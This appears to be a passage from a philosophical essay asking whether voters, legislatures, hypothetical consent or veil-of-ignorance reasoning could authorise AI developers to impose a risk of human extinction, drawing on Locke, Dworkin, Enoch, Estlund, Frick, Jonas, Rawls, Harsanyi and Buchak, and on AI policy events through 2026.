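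### What does a voter agree to?

In Locke's account, the majority binds only people who have joined the community, and living somewhere is doubtful evidence of having joined. Some theorists look to voting instead. According to Ward's *Ballots as Signatures*, the political theorist John Plamenatz thought that people who vote in a free and fair election consent to the authority of whoever wins. On this view, someone who votes for Smith only to keep Brown out still consents to Smith holding the office. Brown's supporters presumably consent too, because they took part in a procedure for giving the office to the winner.

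Ward replies that revolutionary socialists have voted while openly handing out leaflets against the whole system. People under autocrats also vote for the lesser of two evils without accepting the regime. In Ward's view, voting is consent only where people commonly understand it that way. Similarly, setting up the chess pieces again might mean agreeing to another game for $20 in a café where everybody knows that convention, but not in other places, where the player may only be tidying up.

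Even when voting counts as consent, it may be unclear what voters consent to. Ward points out that a vote for town sheriff can't be a far-reaching endorsement of the national government. Suppose a woman votes for a member of Congress, and everyone understands that voters accept the winner's authority. She has perhaps agreed to obey the laws Congress passes, but she hasn't agreed to everything companies do while Congress passes no laws. Likewise, people who vote for a mayor don't consent to the burglaries that the mayor's police fail to prevent.

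Voting also can't show that children or adults who didn't vote have consented. Governments may still have authority over them, as with changes to traffic rules, perhaps because democratic procedures are fair or because everyone needs common rules. That authority is a better defence of government decisions about AI than the claim that everyone has consented. But a fair procedure can justify a risk only if it has produced a decision to accept that risk.

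### Permitting, refusing and failing to decide

A legislature can permit a dangerous activity by law after debating it. In 1957, the US Congress limited nuclear companies' liability for accidents so that they would build power stations. An official report that year had estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. The law may have been a mistake, but legislators had evidence of the danger, openly took responsibility for it and had to face the voters afterwards. If anything can authorise a catastrophic risk on citizens' behalf, a law like this can, although some risks may be so large that no majority has the right to impose them.

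Governments have not accepted the risk of catastrophe in this way through the AI laws they have passed so far. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), existing rules deal with separate problems such as privacy, consumer safety and cybersecurity. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people, but doesn't directly address human extinction. When legislators regulate how a chatbot handles personal data, they are not agreeing to let its developer endanger everyone's life.

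A government can also consider a restriction and reject it. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The veto was an elected official's decision, and it left companies free of the bill's rules. It doesn't show that he accepted a chance of extinction, because a governor may reject one safety law in the hope of getting a better one. By June 2026, New York and California had both passed laws regulating frontier models, the most advanced AI systems (Pillsbury, 2026).

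A legislature that never decides authorises even less. If Jones, the chairman in Simmons's example, had kept the change of date off the agenda, the board members' silence would not have shown that they agreed to it.

### What governments had decided by December 2026

Congress has mostly failed to decide. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, no vote was scheduled on any of the AI proposals, which included a ban on superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). If a bill's sponsors can't get a vote on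 it, its failure to pass shows little about what most legislators think, let alone their voters.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger proposals that were under discussion by 4 December but had not become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

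On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, though developers can choose whether to take part (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* adds that a draft had allowed 90 days and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. The government may be stricter in practice. Hashim and colleagues think that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and they report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But the government is still working out how to check the models, so it can hardly have decided that the risk of extinction is worth taking.

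Governments haven't agreed on which risks to allow either. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

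Legislatures also have only limited power to stop AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Congress could remove much of the danger by stopping American companies, but it couldn't stop Chinese ones. A legislator who fears AI catastrophe might vote against a national ban because she thinks it would only give another country the lead. Her vote wouldn't mean that she found the risk acceptable.

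### Innovation by default

A defender of AI development can reply that democracies rightly leave most innovation alone. Legislatures didn't vote on whether to allow the spreadsheet, for example. People in a free society may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, and a legislature that had to approve every invention would approve very few. On this view, a legislature doesn't need to decide about AI, because society long ago adopted a general rule that people may innovate unless there is good reason to stop them.

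This is a sensible rule for kitchen gadgets and other things that society can learn about by trial and error, but not for risks of human extinction. Democracies already make exceptions for much smaller dangers. A drug company has to test a new medicine before selling it, and an electricity company needs a licence before it starts up a reactor.

The default rule probably covers a translation program or a chess engine. It is much harder to extend to superintelligence, given that the head of a leading AI company has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25%. No regulator would let a company sell a medicine that its own chief executive thought had a 10% chance of killing the patient. But because developers improve their models step by step, they could go from harmless products to dangerous ones without a legislature deciding to let them.

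Locke would object to this too. In section 141 he says a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws to anybody else, because the people entrusted that power to the legislature alone. Legislators who do nothing about AI haven't formally transferred anything, but in practice they leave companies to decide how much risk of extinction everyone bears.

### Has any election been about AI risk?

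A legislature's inaction would be easier to defend if voters had settled the question themselves. The American midterms of November 2026 probably came closest to what Häggström wants, an election centred on AI risk with well-informed voters. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that AI became "a major campaign issue all over the country". The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres.

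But AI doesn't seem to have decided many people's votes. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, quoted in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The ballot contests over data centres were about local construction, and people can vote against a noisy data centre without having any view on superintelligence. Sanders and Buchanan may both be right, since candidates can talk about AI a lot without changing many votes. Either way, the midterms didn't meet Häggström's standard.

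Voters may have minded the risk, whichever candidate they chose. Someone who worries about both AI and grocery prices can vote for only one candidate. If she prefers one candidate on prices and the other on AI, her choice shows at most which issue mattered more to her. If the candidates agree about AI, we can't infer anything about her view of it from her vote.

Transformer, Hashim and colleagues' publication, has already called 2028 "the AI election". If the US presidential candidates disagreed about building superintelligence, and well-informed voters chose the one who wanted to go ahead, the winner could reasonably claim the voters' authority to do so. China's leaders can't make the same claim, because China has no competitive national elections.

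### People with no vote

About 96% of the people whom an AI catastrophe could kill live outside the United States, so even a perfect American election would leave them out. Locke's case for majority rule doesn't extend to them. In section 95 he says that people may form a community without asking outsiders because doing so "injures not the freedom of the rest". An American majority may therefore bind other Americans. But in section 145 he says that, towards foreigners, the whole community is like a single person in the state of nature. In that state, nobody may harm anyone else's life or health.

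The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all", and note that many people attribute its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl was troubled by where the principle might lead. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should be able to vote in American elections because American politics affected them so profoundly.

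The philosopher Robert Goodin thinks the friend had a point. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he asks why people vote with those who live near them. The best reason he finds is that neighbours have more frequent, certain, deep and wide-ranging dealings with each other than with strangers. In an isolated country, such as Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived in the 1850s, an electorate of residents would include everyone affected by its decisions. Today states and companies affect people thousands of miles away, so the same reason favours giving those people a vote.

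Goodin proposes a higher tier of government with limited powers over matters that cross borders. Everyone affected would elect its representatives, but a schoolteacher in Nairobi would still have no vote on bus routes in Ohio. The risk of AI catastrophe is not a frequent or certain interaction between Americans and Kenyans, but its possible effects are as deep as any could be. Goodin allows that a single, unlikely interaction, such as one with an oncologist, can matter more than many routine ones.

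Some theorists would go further and give more votes to people with more at stake, an idea that Angell and Huseby examine in *The All Affected Principle*. Goodin prefers one vote each, but he thinks this is easy to justify only when a body handles so many matters that people's stakes roughly even out. One vote each would also be easy to justify in a body that dealt only with extinction risk, because everyone has a life to lose, though some people have more to gain from AI than others.

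*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments from the principle don't properly explain what is wrong with being affected. In Nozick's example, a woman's choice of whom to marry affects all her suitors, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. According to *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. Neither objection helps AI developers much, because it is clear what is wrong with exposing someone to a substantial chance of being killed, and nobody needs to draw a boundary when everyone is in danger.

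The main rival view is that only people subject to a law need a vote on it. Vuko Andrić defends this view by appealing to the conceptual link between democracy and self-government, according to Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). The schoolteacher in Nairobi doesn't have to obey American AI laws, so on this view she has no claim to vote on them. Goodin replies that even this principle would enfranchise many foreigners, because states apply some criminal laws, such as those against terrorism, to people anywhere. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and Arrhenius conclude that the all-affected principle has to supplement this one.

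Even if the rival view is right, it determines only who may vote on American law. Only French citizens may decide whether France should own missiles, but their vote wouldn't entitle France to fire one at Spain. The schoolteacher might have no right to vote on American AI policy but still have a right that Americans not endanger her life.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

International law gives people some protection against decisions made in other countries, where they have no vote. In the early 20th century, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged land across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to pay for the damage and control the smelter.

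The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody can supply in advance for an AI catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues try to fill this gap with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk of AI causing extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, so a government could dispute that it has this duty. Even a government that has the duty might be able to fulfil it through strict licensing, without a ban.

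States also impose risks on foreigners all the time. Airliners fly over other countries and occasionally crash, and governments build nuclear power stations near their borders. If every such risk required foreigners' votes, Hansson's society of stalemates would extend to the whole world. We usually accept these risks because they are small, because countries impose similar ones on each other, and because after an accident one state can claim compensation from another.

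Some risks of extinction might be small enough to treat in the same way. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. More than 7,600 of them would be outside the United States. But each foreigner would face only a one-in-a-million risk, which is at the bottom of the range where people usually think lethal risks start to matter. Häggström takes the 8,000 deaths seriously but doesn't declare the gamble forbidden on that basis alone. At 5%, the median figure in the survey of AI researchers, each foreigner's risk would be 50,000 times greater and the expected deaths would be 400 million. No government would accept that a neighbour had the right to impose that risk on its people in peacetime. Exactly where the comparison with airliners fails is debatable, but 5% is far beyond that point.

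The other reasons for tolerating risks from abroad, that the risks are mutual and that victims can be compensated, also fail. Kenya doesn't endanger Americans in return, and no one would be left to award or receive damages after human extinction.

Foreigners without a vote may turn to force. Fung and Gray discuss Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This improves the climate in some countries and worsens it in others. The countries it harms have no vote in Texas, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. A country that thought an American company was about to build an uncontrollable superintelligence would have a much stronger motive to use force.

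A foreign government could instead accept the risk by treaty. If Kenya's parliament knowingly ratified an agreement that let American companies build superintelligence under strict safety limits, it would accept the risk for Kenyans roughly as Congress accepted the risk of nuclear power for Americans in 1957. A dictator's signature would carry much less authority. Altman has suggested bypassing governments. In 2016 he told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, because in their position he would ask why OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. According to Truthdig, OpenAI never carried out the plan.

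## What can an agreement that never took place justify?

OpenAI never held Altman's elections, but he could still claim that the world's representatives would have let the company proceed. That would be an appeal to hypothetical consent. Even if he were right, he would have to explain how a vote that never took place can permit anything.

### Dworkin's painting

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973). Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

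Suppose a man owns a painting and doesn't know on Monday that it is valuable. He would sell it to you for $100 if you offered. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. Dworkin thinks it would be unfair for a court to make the man sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday. The man was lucky that you didn't offer on Monday, but his luck gives you no claim on the painting.

The owner would have agreed only out of ignorance, but the same problem arises for the claim that *fully informed* people would accept the AI gamble. Suppose instead that the man refuses $100 for a worthless picture because he wrongly believes it is a Vermeer. He would sell at once if he knew the truth, but you still may not take the picture and leave $100 on his table.

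Dworkin thinks that people who appeal to a hypothetical agreement are usually making a point that doesn't depend on one. Suppose two poker players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first replies that the other would surely have agreed to this if they had discussed it before the game. Dworkin takes the first player to mean that throwing the hand in is obviously fair, which he could have argued without mentioning an agreement. Likewise, a developer who says that everyone would accept the gamble because the odds are so good should just argue that the odds are good.

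### What the patient would have wanted

Dworkin doesn't think hypothetical consent is always irrelevant. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would agree to a transfusion if awake. He loses nothing by not being asked, because his will already favoured the transfusion when the doctor gave it. The painting's owner, by contrast, no longer wants to sell when you demand the painting.

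Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, considers whether hypothetical agreement helps justify the transfusion even in the patient's case. She would agree because she wants to live, see her family and finish her projects. If the transfusion is permissible because she would agree, and she would agree for those reasons, then the reasons alone seem to make it permissible.

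Enoch replies that the doctor doesn't need to know which reasons she has. She might agree out of fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the transfusion would be permissible in each case. The common element is that she would agree. This reply works less well if we ask what someone would accept if she were *rational*, because then we are already asking which reasons are good. Dworkin's objection from the poker game therefore still applies to a developer who claims that any rational person would take the AI gamble.

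Sometimes hypothetical consent is only evidence of what would be good for someone. When you wake a sleeping stranger at a train's last stop, you rely on a safe guess about what the stranger would want. Such evidence is weaker for a gamble. Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest, which is to bet on the horse with the best odds, from her actual interest, which is to bet on the horse that wins. A claim that people would accept the AI gamble can be evidence only of their antecedent interest, and its strength depends on how accurate the assumed odds are.

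A patient's own values can also differ from what is good for her. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the frightened patient, but is unsure whether they may treat the Christian Scientist. Treating her would be "an assault on her very self", because her refusal comes from a commitment that she endorses and that is central to who she is. The other patient may regard his fear as a nuisance he would like to lose.

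People's commitments about AI differ in the same way. A gamble on superintelligence might fit the deepest aims of a cancer researcher who has spent her life looking for cures, even if it makes her nervous. The same gamble would override something central to the life of a monk who believes that humans must not build a mind greater than their own. A developer who dismisses all opposition as nerves mistakes the monk's conviction for something like a fear of needles.

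### Who gets the last word

Even the researcher might object if nobody asked her. Enoch explains why with the example of his daughter, who sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, but if he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because he should be the one to decide what goes on his food.

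Enoch concludes that actual consent can protect both non-alienation, which means that people can live according to their deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the last word on matters that are theirs to decide. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect non-alienation, but it can't protect sovereignty, since a person exercises sovereignty only by actually deciding. A dictator whose policies suited everyone's deepest values would still deny them sovereignty. Enoch therefore considers it "hopeless" to base political authority on hypothetical consent.

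AI affects everyone, so nobody has sovereignty over it as Enoch has over his dinner. A defender of AI development could raise this as an objection, but the company has no such sovereignty either. If the decision belongs to everyone together, each person can at least claim a share in making it.

People can also care about being asked even when they would say yes. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it while he was away. Similarly, many people might vote for a careful project to build superintelligence and still be outraged that a company went ahead without a vote.

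### Fair principles without promises

Rawls and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon use imagined agreement to test principles, and neither test requires anyone to have actually agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls's original position as a point of view we can adopt when reasoning about the basic principles of justice. In Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it violates rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement.

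In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, Stark (2000) argues that Dworkin's objection does not refute this use of hypothetical consent. She accepts that an imagined agreement can't bind people as a contract does. If a man weeds her garden without asking and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to pay it, she owes him nothing. But most moral principles, such as the prohibition on torture, apply to people whether or not they have actually consented to them.

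Stark extends this to politics by separating whether a principle is justified from whether people have an obligation that the state may enforce. Hypothetical consent can justify a principle by showing that everyone has reason to accept it. The obligation needs another basis, which Rawls, for example, finds in a natural duty to support just institutions.

This helps AI developers more than it might seem to. They want to act in a way that endangers others, not to collect $25 from anybody, and we often justify such acts by appealing to a principle. Pedestrians have never signed an agreement letting other people drive, but a rule allowing careful driving may be one that nobody could reasonably reject. A developer could defend a rule for AI in the same way, without pretending that anyone had agreed to it.

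But the rule would have to specify who may decide to take the risk. One candidate is "People may build superintelligence if the expected benefits are large enough." Another is "People may build it only after a public decision to accept the risk," which offers most of the same benefits with better protection against a developer who misjudges the odds or ignores other people's interests. Someone who could be killed by the developer's mistake seems to have a reasonable objection to the more permissive rule. So the rule people would agree to may be one that requires their actual agreement, or at least a vote.

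### Can it be wrong to refuse?

A developer could also argue that people *ought* to accept the gamble, so a refusal wouldn't count. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, defends a theory of this kind, which he calls normative consent. He starts from the familiar idea that consent given under duress, for example, is void. He argues that a refusal can also be void if refusing to accept someone's authority would be wrong, and that the person is then under that authority as if he had agreed.

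In Estlund's example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses. Estlund thinks it would be absurd if Joe could escape her authority just by being despicable. Joe has to obey even when she makes a small mistake, such as sending him for bandages when he rightly thinks they should find water first.

In *Against Normative Consent* (2016), Frank presents a dilemma for this theory. If Joe's duty to agree comes from a duty to do exactly what he would be agreeing to, then he already had that duty and consent adds nothing. If it comes from a less specific duty, such as a duty to help the injured, then he can choose how to fulfil it, and obeying the flight attendant is only one way. Frank compares this to a neighbour who has promised to lend out one of his garden tools each month. He has to lend something, but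 nobody can insist on the hedge trimmer. Joe probably has few other useful ways to help in a burning aircraft, so the objection is weaker against the flight attendant than against governments, Frank's main target.

This objection is very strong against AI developers. Even if everyone has a duty to help the sick, that duty doesn't require them to accept one company's gamble on superintelligence. They could instead pay for medical research, support narrow AI that designs drugs, or accept superintelligence later, when it is safer.

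Refusing could still be wrong. If a new AI system would cure malaria and carried a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, a man who blocked it out of spite would be doing something terrible. But morality doesn't usually require people to take large risks for strangers. Giving a kidney to a stranger can save a life, and the donor's chance of dying is far below 1%, but most people don't think it is wrong to decline. It would be strange if people were obliged to accept a 5% chance of death from AI, especially when it also endangers their children. The sick have a serious complaint if others delay a cure without good reason, but wanting to keep one's family alive is a good reason to delay it.

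Estlund himself points out that even wrongful refusals often count. If you have lent me your car several times and I selfishly refuse to lend you mine, you still may not take it. But if a roommate never lets you play the stereo, he thinks the refusals eventually stop counting. He isn't sure where the line falls, but suggests it may matter whether ignoring the refusal would permit interference with someone's person or property. Ignoring Joe's refusal only gives Joe a duty to obey, whereas ignoring a refusal of the AI gamble would let a company endanger people's lives, which looks much more like taking the car. Normative consent might be more useful to an international regulator trying to make AI safe, since a developer who refused to accept a competent regulator's authority would be rather like Joe.

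### A million children

Scanlon's contractualism needs some way to handle risk, because almost any useful activity might kill someone. In 2015, Johann Frick proposed ex ante contractualism, a version based on what each person could accept *before* anyone knows who will be harmed. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains it through Frick's main example.

A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will certainly save them all but will paralyse one of each child's legs. A second vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because it doesn't work. Each child's outcome is independent of the others, so about a thousand children will die if we choose the second vaccine.

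Frick argues that we should think about one child at a time. Rüger supposes that for a girl named Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her an expected 8, and the risky one gives her 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. If we cared only about Ann, we would choose the risky vaccine. The same is true of every other child, so we can tell each child, even those who die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. Ex post contractualists look instead at the harms people actually suffer. They would choose the safe vaccine, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child who can't use one leg.

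Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it. In one of his counterexamples, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weaker than the rest. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so by Frick's method you should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why hiding who is in which box should make such a difference.

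This objection doesn't apply directly to human extinction. The hostage in the weak box dies so that the others can avoid a smaller injury, but nobody would survive extinction to benefit from anyone else's death. Frick's method therefore seems to offer AI developers their best argument so far. Developers could justify the gamble to each person separately if it were in each person's interest beforehand.

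But the children all have the same prospects, and they will all die if nobody vaccinates them. With AI, a woman with months to live may have little to lose, while her healthy granddaughter may have seventy years to lose, so a gamble that is good for one may be bad for the other.

Frick's method also does not distinguish independent risks from a risk that everyone will die together. Imagine another vaccine with a 99.9% chance of working perfectly for all the children and a 0.1% chance of failing for all of them. Ann's expected well-being is still 9.99 and the expected number of deaths is still a thousand, so the method ranks this vaccine equal to the one with independent risks. But if these were the only children on Earth, the new vaccine would carry a 0.1% chance of ending humanity, while the other would almost certainly leave about 999,000 survivors. Many people would think this difference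 mattered a great deal. A contractualist could reply that Ann cares whether other children survive, and so has a personal reason to prefer independent risks. But then the importance of humanity's survival would depend on how much the people now alive cared about it.

Ex post contractualism has a different problem. Zameska describes it as counting the full value of an outcome, however improbable. If so, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction seems to give people as strong a complaint as a 10% chance. Jussi Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This would distinguish a tiny risk from a large one. But it still compares individuals' objections, so it isn't clear how it would count the loss of people who would never be born.

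### Jonas's prohibition

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may ever stake the existence of humanity as a whole, whatever the possible gain. He allowed that a person may risk her own life, and that a statesman may sometimes risk his nation's future to prevent a terrible evil, though not to improve a good situation. But he held that humanity has no right to commit suicide. Future people can't consent to a gamble that would prevent them from existing, and Jonas denied that we may assume their consent.

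Jonas applied this to medicine too. A patient may sensibly choose a treatment that will either cure or kill her, but he thought humanity should prefer imperfect remedies to a promising cure that might be fatal. The patient's death, unlike humanity's, would leave other people alive.

This is hard to accept as an absolute rule. Humanity already faces some risk of extinction from asteroids, pandemics and perhaps nuclear war, so every policy stakes humanity's existence to some degree. If building a safe AI reduced the total risk from 2% to 1%, a rule that forbade it because of the remaining 1% would make extinction more likely. Jonas could perhaps allow this case, since the purpose would be to save humanity rather than improve it. His distinction would still rule out gambling humanity's existence to cure cancer or make everyone rich, because humanity can survive without either.

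Some philosophers will also deny that we can wrong people by preventing them from existing. Jonas anticipated this objection and held that the duty to preserve humanity is not owed to particular future people. His view therefore doesn't require a victim, but people who don't believe in such a duty would have to accept it as basic.

### The public is awake

Doctors may presume an unconscious patient's consent because she can't answer and may die before she wakes. If she would wake safely in an hour, they would have to wait and ask her. They couldn't sedate her so they could keep presuming her consent. A company that hid a dangerous project until it was too late for anyone to object would be doing something similar.

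Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Even if the comparison is right about the stakes, most adults, unlike an unconscious patient, can be asked for their consent. They can read about the risks, answer surveys and vote, and tens of thousands have already signed statements refusing it.

A developer may answer that the public doesn't understand AI. Enoch discusses a man who is about to step onto an unstable bridge and doesn't speak your language. Until an interpreter arrives, you may be justified in holding him back, because he would agree if he knew about the danger. After that, you have to explain the danger to him and let him decide. Experts on AI have had years to explain it to the public, and they can continue to do so. The developer also wants to expose everyone to a danger, rather than protect them from one as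 the man's rescuer does.

The best reply is that eight billion people would never all agree even if we asked them, so whatever we do about AI, some people will have to live with a decision they rejected. The philosopher Thomas Nagel makes a similar point about states, in a passage that Stark quotes. People are born under political institutions that they can't choose and mostly can't leave. Nagel thinks the closest we can come to making those institutions voluntary is to show that everyone has sufficient reason to accept them.

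Stark finds even this claim of closeness misleading. If surgeons operate on a woman against her will, the operation isn't voluntary, however good her reasons for having it. Nagel's argument also fits states better than it fits AI. People can hardly live together without some government, but they have always lived without superintelligence and could wait for it while they argued. If unanimity is impossible, we need a fair way to decide without it, such as a vote. A developer's estimate of how people would have voted isn't a fair substitute, because it gives those who would have lost no chance to persuade the others.

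Infants and people who don't yet exist can't give or refuse consent, so someone has to judge what they would accept. Parents make such judgments when they agree to a dangerous operation for a sick child. They can do so because the operation is for the child's own good and they are responsible for her, but this doesn't entitle them to accept risks on behalf of other people's children.

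## Would people behind a veil of ignorance accept a catastrophic gamble?

To judge what everyone would accept, Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing rules for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". These people don't know who they will be, so they can't favour their own class, talents or beliefs. Even if such a choice can't bind real people, it may show whether a risk is fair, and it is one way to support premise H1 of the argument from hypothetical consent. But Rawls and Harsanyi drew different rules from nearly the same thought experiment, and a gamble with a small chance of catastrophe can be acceptable under one rule and unacceptable under the other.

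### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a rich man who prefers capitalism because he would be a minor official under socialism. This is a personal preference. It would be a moral judgment only if he chose as though he had an equal chance of being any member of society, from the best off to the worst off.

Harsanyi assumes that such a chooser maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In a society of *n* people, the chance of being any one of them is 1/*n*, so the expected utility is (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, the average utility of the society's members. An impartial and rational person therefore prefers whichever society has the highest average.

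Rawls denies that people behind the veil can assign probabilities to being any particular person. He thinks they should follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If one society gives its two members 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 each, Harsanyi's chooser takes the first because its average is higher, at 5 rather than 4. Rawls's chooser takes the second because its worst-off member gets 4 rather than 1.

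Rawls doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, lists three conditions under which he thinks it makes sense:

- The choosers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes far below that minimum, which the choosers could not tolerate.

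### The flight to Chicago

Harsanyi thinks maximin is absurd. In his example, you live in New York and must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, and death is worse than a bad job, so under maximin you should stay, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. Someone who consistently followed the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

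Rawls replied that maximin is a "macro" principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for small decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense", because he could easily scale up his examples. A health service that always gave priority to the most hopelessly ill, however little it could do for them, would repeat the doctor's mistake several hundred thousand times.

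The reply would be of limited use to AI developers, because a decision to build superintelligence is so large that a macro principle might apply to it. But Rawls meant maximin for dividing up things like income and opportunity, and applying it to a single gamble with everyone's life goes beyond his theory.

Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If he offers you a choice between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses, you would be silly to turn down both. If you pick the first, you are acting as though her chance of winning is at least one half, even if you never think of a number. Similarly, someone who follows maximin acts as though the worst outcome is nearly certain, and Harsanyi sees no justification for believing that.

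Harsanyi treats the dispute as one about rational choice, and on those terms he has the stronger argument. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that this misdescribes the disagreement. On Moehler's reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model people as autonomous and as owing each other reciprocity, whereas Harsanyi gives each person an equal chance of being anyone to model an impersonal point of view from which we add up everyone's utility. If so, someone who says that people behind the veil would accept the AI gamble has already taken a moral position by choosing which version of the veil to use.

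### Putting numbers on the gamble

Suppose life without superintelligence is worth 1 to everyone for certain. Building superintelligence has probability *p* of killing everyone, an outcome worth 0, and otherwise gives everyone a life worth 10. A person's acceptable-risk threshold is the highest *p* at which they would take the gamble.

Harsanyi's rule and maximin both give answers that are hard to believe. The expected utility of the gamble is 10 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 as long as *p* is below 90%, so Harsanyi's chooser would accept an 89% chance of extinction. A chooser who follows maximin would refuse at any probability above zero, even one in a trillion.

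Lara Buchak, a philosopher, defends a rule that can fall between them. She thinks rational people can differ in their risk attitude, meaning how much weight they give to bad outcomes compared with good ones of equal probability. Her rule starts with the worst outcome, which a person is sure to get at least, and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting it. With the outcomes ordered from worst (*x*₁) to best (*x*ₙ), the risk-weighted expected utility is

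*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)],

where *P*ᵢ is the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or something better. If *r* leaves every probability as it is, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility. If *r* gives no weight to anything short of certainty, it is maximin.

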